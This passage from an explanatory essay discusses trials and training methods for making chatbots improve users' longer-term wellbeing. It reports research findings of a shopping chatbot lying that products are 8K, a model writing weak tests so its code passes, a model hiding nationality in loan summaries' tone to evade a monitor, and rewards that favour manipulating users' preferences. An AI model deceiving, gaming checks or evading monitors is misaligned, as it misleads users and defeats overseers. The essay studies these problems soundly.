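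Missing answers can reverse a result. Suppose that validating first earns an average rating of 5 and everyone rates it. Half of the people who get questioning first would rate it 6, and the other half, who are annoyed, would rate it 3, so its true average is 4.5. If only one in three of the annoyed users gives a rating, the recorded average is 5.25 and questioning appears better. Reweighting may correct only part of this bias, so it is better to prevent missing answers, for instance by sending the survey outside the chatbot and paying people to complete it whether or not they still use the product.

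An opening that people like may also bring them back more often, so enthusiastic users would contribute more sessions to the averages. Louie and colleagues had the same issue because their students decided when to practise and had between one and 14 draws each. The company should report the number of later sessions as a separate outcome.

### Consent and the ethics of randomizing support

Researchers already randomize emotional support. In the trial behind *Personalizing digital mental health*, participants had a one in seven chance each day of getting no supportive message. *Optimizing Engagement with Digital Mental Health Resources* describes a plan to randomize visitors to a mental health screening website as part of the site's normal service. Companies also run A/B tests on chatbots, as OpenAI did before it released the sycophantic GPT-4o update. A company that gives everyone the same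 untested opening is also running an experiment, but without a comparison group.

This argument justifies comparing two openings that the company could reasonably have chosen anyway, but not withholding help or assigning some users to flattery that the company expects to harm them. A person who describes a quarrel is also entitled to assume that the reply depends on what they wrote, so the company should tell them in advance if part of the reply is random.

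Few people read terms of service, so they are a poor way to tell users about a trial. Participants in My Heart Counts have to pass a quiz on the consent form, and they can later decline the coaching trial while staying in the larger study. Louie and colleagues visited the class and explained that different students would get different activities. A chatbot company could similarly explain that openings vary at random, that software will scan messages for signs of distress and that a survey will follow. It could also let people leave the trial without losing access to the chatbot.

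Telling people which opening they are getting could distort the results. When Hofer and colleagues explained their methods to nine participants, some changed their minds about messages they had already ranked. On a scale of 1 to 10, where 1 is best, the average rank of templates chosen by the bandit improved from 7.2 to 6.6, while that of messages from the plain language model worsened from 3.5 to 4.1. Researchers could reasonably hide each random assignment during the trial and disclose it afterwards, provided participants agreed to this at the start.

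People's choices matter for the science as well as the ethics. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), based on a 28-day trial with ChatGPT, argues that support from an AI is better only for people who choose it. If so, randomly assigned support may look worse than it does in ordinary use. The design above reduces this problem by respecting explicit requests, but its results then apply only to users who don't mind how the chatbot begins.

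The distress filter will also make mistakes. A trial of 5,200 people would include about 21,000 sessions. If 1% of them involved someone in acute distress and the filter missed one in ten of those, about 21 such sessions would enter the trial. Both openings therefore have to be safe for people who should have been excluded, and someone independent of the product team should be able to stop the trial. The people the filter catches may be the ones most affected by how a chatbot responds, but the trial would provide no evidence about which opening is better for them.

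## Training assistants on later outcomes

From the trial sketched above, a company would learn which opening left users better off two weeks later. It could then use the two-week answers as the reward when it trains the chatbot. But training needs many scores soon after each reply, and follow-up answers come late and in small numbers. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to simulate the later result, predict it from early signs, or collect it only where it is most useful.

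### Rating a reply after a simulated consequence

Someone who rates advice before acting on it has to guess how things will turn out, and the advice itself influences the guess. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that training on such ratings favours replies that raise people's hopes. Write $z$ for the person's state of mind after the chat, $s$ for the true state of the world, and $U$ for how well things go for the person. An immediate rating reflects the *foresight value*, and a rating given after the consequences reflects the *hindsight value*:

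$$V_{\text{foresight}} = E_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[U(s,z)\big] \qquad\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = E_{s \sim P}\big[U(s,z)\big]$$

Here $b$ is what the person believes after the chat, and $P$ is a model of the world that the chat can't influence. The person's state of mind still matters for the hindsight value, because it affects what they do.

Suppose a customer needs an 8K television, but the shop has only 4K sets. A suitable purchase is worth 1 to the customer, an unsuitable one −1, and no purchase 0. If the chatbot falsely says a set is 8K, the customer buys it, expecting a value of 1 but getting −1. If it tells the truth, the customer buys nothing, and the expected and actual values are both 0. The lie therefore scores one point higher than the truth when the customer rates the chatbot immediately, and one point lower in hindsight.

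Waiting for real consequences is slow, and exposing people to bad ones is unethical, so Liang and colleagues simulated them:

1. A language model plays a customer with one requirement and asks a shopping chatbot about three products. Only the chatbot can see all their features.
2. The simulated customer buys one of the products, or nothing.
3. The software reveals whether the purchase meets the requirement.
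4. The simulated customer compares two such episodes and picks the one with better service.
5. The researchers train the chatbot on 10,000 of these comparisons.

Another chatbot was trained on comparisons made before step 3. As it trained, simulated customers became more satisfied while their actual results got worse, until the average purchase did more harm than good. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two products had 8K screens when neither did. For the chatbot trained with hindsight, satisfaction and actual results improved together.

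Liang and colleagues then had 200 people each shop with one of the two chatbots in an imaginary scenario. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
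| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that collected only the first rating would have seen almost no difference between them.

In this study, the "later" result came a few minutes later, and the researchers could look up the right answer in a table of product features. No such table exists for a quarrel with a friend, so the simulator would have to predict how the friend would react. Liang and colleagues point out that mistakes in the simulator don't reward deception, because those mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot told the user. But they can still lead to bad advice. If simulated friends forgive blunt messages more readily than real ones, the chatbot will learn to recommend blunt messages. The training also reduced general sycophancy only slightly, from 0.685 to 0.667 on a standard test where lower is better.

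### Rewarding the whole conversation

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extend the reward to the end of the chat instead of beyond it. They score a conversation as

$$R^* = \text{task success} \;-\; \min(\lambda \times \text{length},\, 1) \;+\; \text{judge's score}.$$

Task success can mean, for example, that the final code works. The second term penalizes long exchanges, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The judge is a language model that rates how engaging the conversation was on a scale from 0 to 1. To score a single reply, the software continues the conversation several times with a simulated user, usually for only a few turns, and averages the results.

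A clarifying question achieves nothing by itself, but this conversation-level reward gives it credit for the better answer it leads to. In one example, a user asked for a function to split a text file into words. The original model guessed at the details and deleted common words, which the user hadn't asked for. The retrained model asked about the details first and then produced working code. The conversation-level reward scored the question above the original model's reply, while a reward for immediate helpfulness ranked them the other way around.

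Wu and colleagues report an average gain of 18.5% in task performance over the best alternative. The gains were small in absolute terms, because the model was small and did badly to begin with. Correct maths answers rose from 12.5% to 16.5%, and working code from 11% to 13%. A study with 201 people who wrote documents with an AI assistant gives better evidence of a benefit. Compared with people using the original model, those using the retrained one were 17.6% more satisfied and spent 10.4% less time.

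The retrained model also asked more unnecessary questions. On a separate test, it asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16%, but also on 28% of clear ones, up from 10%.

Wu and colleagues call these gains "long-term", but the reward doesn't count anything that happens after the conversation ends. A chat about a quarrel with a friend also has no reference solution for measuring task success. A developer who left task success out of the reward would be rewarding short, engaging conversations, regardless of their effect on the friendship.

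### Predicting a result that takes 60 days

Spotify's podcast recommendations are meant to help people find shows they will keep listening to. The company measures this by counting the days on which someone listens to a show in the 60 days after discovering it. The full result therefore takes 60 days to collect, and no listener has a complete record for a newly released show.

In *Impatient Bandits*, Zhang and colleagues use each day's listening as partial information about the 60-day total. From older shows, their software learns how listening on each day relates to listening later. It then updates its estimate for a new show as the days pass, and keeps track of how uncertain the estimate is. With a single early measurement $e$ and a final result $R$, both normally distributed, the calculation would be

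$$E[R \mid e] = \mu_R + \rho\,\frac{\sigma_R}{\sigma_e}(e - \mu_e), \qquad \operatorname{Var}(R \mid e) = (1-\rho^2)\,\sigma_R^2,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the averages and standard deviations, and $\rho$ is the correlation. If $\rho$ is 0.8, the early measurement removes 64% of the variance in the final result. The bandit then draws a plausible value for each show from its current estimate and recommends the show with the highest draw. Shows with uncertain estimates sometimes draw high values, so they get a chance too.

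In simulations with Spotify's data, a bandit that used only whether people returned on the second day kept recommending worse shows. The progressive version did almost as well as one that received all 60 days of data immediately. Without the older data, though, it did about as badly as a bandit that waited the full 60 days.

Spotify also ran a two-month A/B test in a system with hundreds of millions of users. The comparison group's software had to wait for complete 60-day records. For recently released shows, the new method increased listening days per recommendation by more than 50%. Across all shows on the same part of the home page, the increase was 7%, although people tried slightly fewer new shows. The tested version used the predictions but didn't deliberately explore.

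This is good evidence that software can learn from a delayed outcome without waiting for it. But the outcome is still use of the product, and a similar target would have counted against Mindsurf, even though its benefits lasted after most women had stopped opening it. The predictions could also mislead if a new kind of recommendation changed how early listening relates to later listening. Unlike a system trained only on a surrogate, this one would eventually detect the change, because it keeps receiving full 60-day records.

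### Choosing whom to ask again

Spotify gets its 60-day outcome automatically, but a chatbot company would have to ask people, who soon tire of surveys. In *The Surrogate Is Not the Reward*, Lee and Kosorok (2026) work out how to allocate a limited number of follow-ups. Their software chooses an action, receives an early measurement such as a rating, and only then decides whether to collect the true outcome.

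A follow-up is most useful when the policies being compared would choose different actions in the situation and the early measurement leaves a lot of doubt about the outcome. Asking again in two weeks would add little if a user has reported that a spreadsheet formula gives the right total, but it could add a lot after a highly rated chat about a quarrel.

The software fills in missing outcomes with predictions, and corrects them using the outcomes it does collect. Let $h$ be the predicted outcome, $Y$ the true one, $\rho$ the probability of following up, and $Q$ equal to 1 if the software follows up and 0 if it doesn't. The learner uses

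$$\Phi = h + \frac{Q}{\rho}\,(Y - h).$$

Suppose the predicted wellbeing score is 60, the true score is 50, and the software follows up a quarter of the time. When it does, $\Phi = 60 + 4 \times (-10) = 20$. When it doesn't, $\Phi = 60$. The average is $0.25 \times 20 + 0.75 \times 60 = 50$, which is the true score. A poor prediction adds noise but doesn't bias the average.

Lee and Kosorok also prove an upper limit on how much reward the software loses by not following the best available policy from the start. With $T$ decisions and $B$ follow-ups, the limit grows roughly in proportion to $1 + \sqrt{T/B}$. This factor is 2 if the software follows up on every decision and 11 if it follows up on one in a hundred, so using a hundredth as many surveys makes the limit only about five and a half times as high.

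They tested the method on artificial data and on records of people watching videos. Surveys create a further problem because the method assumes the software gets an outcome whenever it requests one. If people whose friendship has ended ignore the survey, their outcomes are missing and the correction no longer works.

It also matters when people get the survey. In the study by Gebreegziabher and colleagues, the browser extension waited to survey people until they received an email that matched an earlier chat in topic and wording, on average 44 hours later. One participant had confidently passed on a chatbot's account of a workplace policy before a colleague pointed out that it was out of date. The researchers didn't train a model on the later ratings. An email trigger suits outcomes that produce a confirmation email, such as travel bookings and purchases, but would miss others, such as a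 friendship recovering.

### Training for a person's skill

The later outcome can also be what someone is able to do without the software. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024), participants chose exercise programmes for fictitious patients. For each patient, the software could give no help, a recommendation with an explanation, an explanation alone, or help on request.

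The researchers first gave 142 people a randomly chosen type of help at each decision, much as in a micro-randomized trial. They then used reinforcement learning on these records to estimate the long-run value of each type of help in each situation, which included what the person knew, how certain the AI was, and the person's *need for cognition* (how much they like demanding mental work). They trained one policy for accuracy on the current cases, another for learning, measured by questions afterwards, and others for a mixture of the two.

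They then tested the policies in two experiments, with 316 and 964 people. In both, people made more accurate decisions with the accuracy policy than with the other kinds of support. People learned more with the learning policy than with the accuracy policy only in the smaller experiment, and only if they had a low need for cognition. AlphaGalileo's press release about the work, *AI Recommendations*, reports the gain in accuracy but not the weak result for learning.

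Buçinca and colleagues suggest two reasons. The first is that learning gives a weaker signal than accuracy, which the software can measure after every decision. The second is that none of the four types of help may reliably teach people anything, in which case no reward could have made the policy work. GPT Tutor, which caused no detectable loss of learning in the maths trial, relied on instructions that its designers had written. Inventing a better kind of help may improve users' skills more than choosing better among the existing kinds.

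### When training changes the person who gives the rating

Rewarding an assistant for how satisfied people are later creates a new problem, because the assistant can influence what satisfies them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. If training rewards the assistant for her future satisfaction, it may learn to soothe her worries about her health, because that satisfies her more than constant encouragement to eat well. Alice ends up happy eating junk food, an outcome that would have horrified her when she first asked for help.

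Carroll and colleagues describe such cases with a reward function that depends on the person's state of mind, $\theta_t$, which the system's actions can change. A system that adds up the person's satisfaction at each moment maximizes

$$R_{\theta_1}(a_1) + R_{\theta_2}(a_2) + \dots + R_{\theta_H}(a_H),$$

where $a_t$ is the system's action at step $t$ and $H$ is the number of steps it looks ahead. In their example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. Showing him one costs 100 points, but it turns him into a believer who gives 100 points for each further one. Over one step, showing them loses 100 points. Over two steps it breaks even, and over ten it gains 800, so a far-sighted system converts him.

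A chatbot rewarded for low user regret two weeks after a quarrel with a friend could help the user repair the friendship or persuade them that the friend was never worth much. If either worked, the user might report little regret.

Judging the outcome from another point in the person's life doesn't solve the problem:

| Whose judgment counts | Reason for using it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
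| The person at each moment | They are the one living through it | The system gains by making them easier to satisfy, as with Bob |
| The person at the end | People often judge better in retrospect | Any influence counts as good if the changed person approves of it |
| The person at the start | The system gains nothing by changing their standards | It may hold them to goals they would have outgrown, or lead them into a life they come to dislike |
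| Every version of the person they could become | Nobody could object to the result | Often the system may do nothing at all |

Carroll and colleagues compared eight such objectives and found that each either permitted harmful influence or was too cautious to be useful. They also point out that the mathematics doesn't show which influence is bad. The same calculation used for Bob could also describe a therapist who helps a patient enjoy something they used to dread.

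These examples are theoretical, so they show what a reward would favour, not what a trained chatbot has learned to do. Williams and colleagues trained chatbots that learned to manipulate susceptible simulated users, but the reward was for immediate approval. Chatbots can still influence people. In Luettgau and colleagues' trial, three quarters of the people who discussed a problem with GPT-4o said they had followed its advice.

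### Why a short horizon can be safer

Training on a longer horizon can help or harm users. Carroll and colleagues give clickbait as a case where it helps, because people click on it now but trust the service less later. But a longer horizon can also reward a system for changing users in ways that make them easier to please later. With a short horizon, a reply gets no credit for that later effect.

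Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose keeping the horizon short and getting the foresight from people. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action for everything that follows it. Their method, called *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval*, rewards it only for

$$r^{I}_t + r^{A}_t,$$

where $r^I_t$ is the immediate reward and $r^A_t$ is an overseer's judgment, made without seeing what happened next, of how useful the action will be later. An overseer who thought that asking about the friend's view would help could reward that question straight away.

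In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It got one reward for correct tests and another for a program that passed them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct tests that almost any program would pass. With the short-horizon method, its measured reward was lower, but its programs did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

In another experiment, the model had to summarize loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decide on each one using only the summary. The researchers had constructed the data so that nationality predicted the rewarded decision perfectly. With ordinary training, the model learned to reveal nationality through the tone of the summary, for instance by describing an English applicant's finances more negatively than a Welsh applicant's identical ones. A monitor that looked for mentions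 of nationality did not detect this. With short-horizon training, nationality made no difference to the decisions.

Farquhar and colleagues then had a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision, and based the summary's reward on the result instead of the overseer's judgment. The hidden signals came back, so the researchers criticize hindsight feedback, including the method of Liang and colleagues, and argue that approval should depend on whether a plan looks good rather than on what it leads to.

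Yet their own method doesn't prevent sycophancy within a single reply, the problem hindsight feedback is meant to solve, because flattery brings an immediate reward. They also expect their method to miss good strategies that overseers don't understand, and in early 2025 they didn't recommend it for the systems of the time.

Which risk is greater depends on the outcome. Hindsight is fairly safe if the score depends on a fact that no reply can change, such as whether a television has an 8K screen. But if the score is a person's own report of their satisfaction, a chatbot can raise it by changing the person.

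When users ask for help with a quarrel with a friend, a developer could use later outcomes to inform the overseers instead of rewarding the chatbot for them directly. Suppose a trial found that asking early about the friend's view led to more progress after two weeks. Overseers could then approve of such questions, and no reply would be rewarded for how its own user fared. This protection weakens if the developer keeps rewriting the overseers' guidelines to match what the latest model's users report, because that gradually brings back the reward for outcomes.

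### Who decides what counts as wellbeing

A chatbot trained to improve people's lives needs a definition of a better life, and the company that writes that definition may not share its users' values. For example, a user may have good reasons to end a difficult friendship that someone else would want to save. Critics of wellbeing training therefore call it paternalistic. They also expect many people to find such an assistant intrusive or preachy.

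Anderson and colleagues reply that companies should leave the ordinary chatbot unchanged and offer at least one optional mode trained for long-term wellbeing. Users would choose a role for the assistant. A *concierge* does what they ask, a *collaborator* thinks a problem through with them, and a *coach* challenges them. When the assistant disagrees, it would briefly give a reason based on the user's stated goals or on evidence. Users could overrule it, change the goal or switch to another mode.

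For example, a user might keep asking whether a love interest's ambiguous messages are a good sign. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer once, but repeating it for weeks can delay an honest look at the situation. In coach mode, the assistant could point out the pattern and ask whether the user wants a different kind of help.

This answers part of the objection, because a user who chooses a coach has consented to some disagreement. But the company still describes the coach and decides which mode appears first, and Anderson and colleagues accept that such choices can steer people. The right to overrule also doesn't settle which of a person's wishes should count. Alice chose the strict assistant when she was worried about her health, but she can switch it off when she wants junk food. That protects her freedom, but it means the mode will help her only while she keeps it on.

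An optional mode may also reach few of the people who need it. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, more than half of participants chose the sycophantic chatbot over neutral and challenging ones. Anderson and colleagues haven't tested their proposal, so it is unclear who would turn the mode on or whether they would be better off.

### Noisy and private outcomes

Even if everyone agreed on the goal, a survey two weeks later would be a poor training signal for individual replies, because its score reflects dozens of replies and everything else that happened in the meantime. People whose lives have got worse may not answer. Linking survey answers to conversations also gives the company a sensitive record.

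Anderson and colleagues agree that this is difficult, but argue that companies already train on engagement and similar measures, which also affect people's lives without anyone checking how. They suggest using voluntary follow-ups to evaluate a chatbot first, and training on them only once researchers have validated them. They also describe three kinds of training signal, from cheapest to most expensive:

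- Scores for features of a single reply that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as inviting the user to consider another person's perspective.
- A model that predicts from part of a conversation how things will eventually turn out.
- Direct comparisons between whole conversations, based on how much regret or clarity people reported later.

The signal that is easiest to collect is also the easiest to game, since a chatbot could learn to add a token question about the friend to every reply. The chatbot's designers would have to keep checking the signal against the later outcomes it stands for.

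Gebreegziabher and colleagues limited the loss of privacy with a browser extension that kept browsing history on the participant's computer and asked for permission to share only the part from between a chat and the related email. A company could also ask permission for each follow-up, though it would probably get fewer answers.

### What OpenAI says it aims for

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced an earlier version, gives the default style as "warm, empathetic, and helpful" and describes a balance between users' autonomy and precautions against harm. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganized the document around five values, including human agency and care. Models should serve what people value, and people's instructions are usually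 the clearest evidence of what they value. This can be hard to apply when someone gives conflicting instructions, as Alice did in her two requests, both of which were clear.

A company can publish an aim without rewarding its models for meeting it in training, and there is little public evidence of how closely training follows published aims. OpenAI tests whether its models behave as its Model Spec describes. For an earlier version, Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* reports that the company used a range of test scenarios and a pilot study with more than 1,000 users. Early results had improved, though OpenAI acknowledged that more work remained.

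Such tests can show whether replies match the document, but not how users are doing weeks later. Anderson and colleagues want any company that advertises a wellbeing mode to say what it trained the mode for, and to repeat the same wellbeing evaluations after each major update. If those evaluations included follow-ups with users, outsiders could check whether a new model with better ratings had also left people better off.
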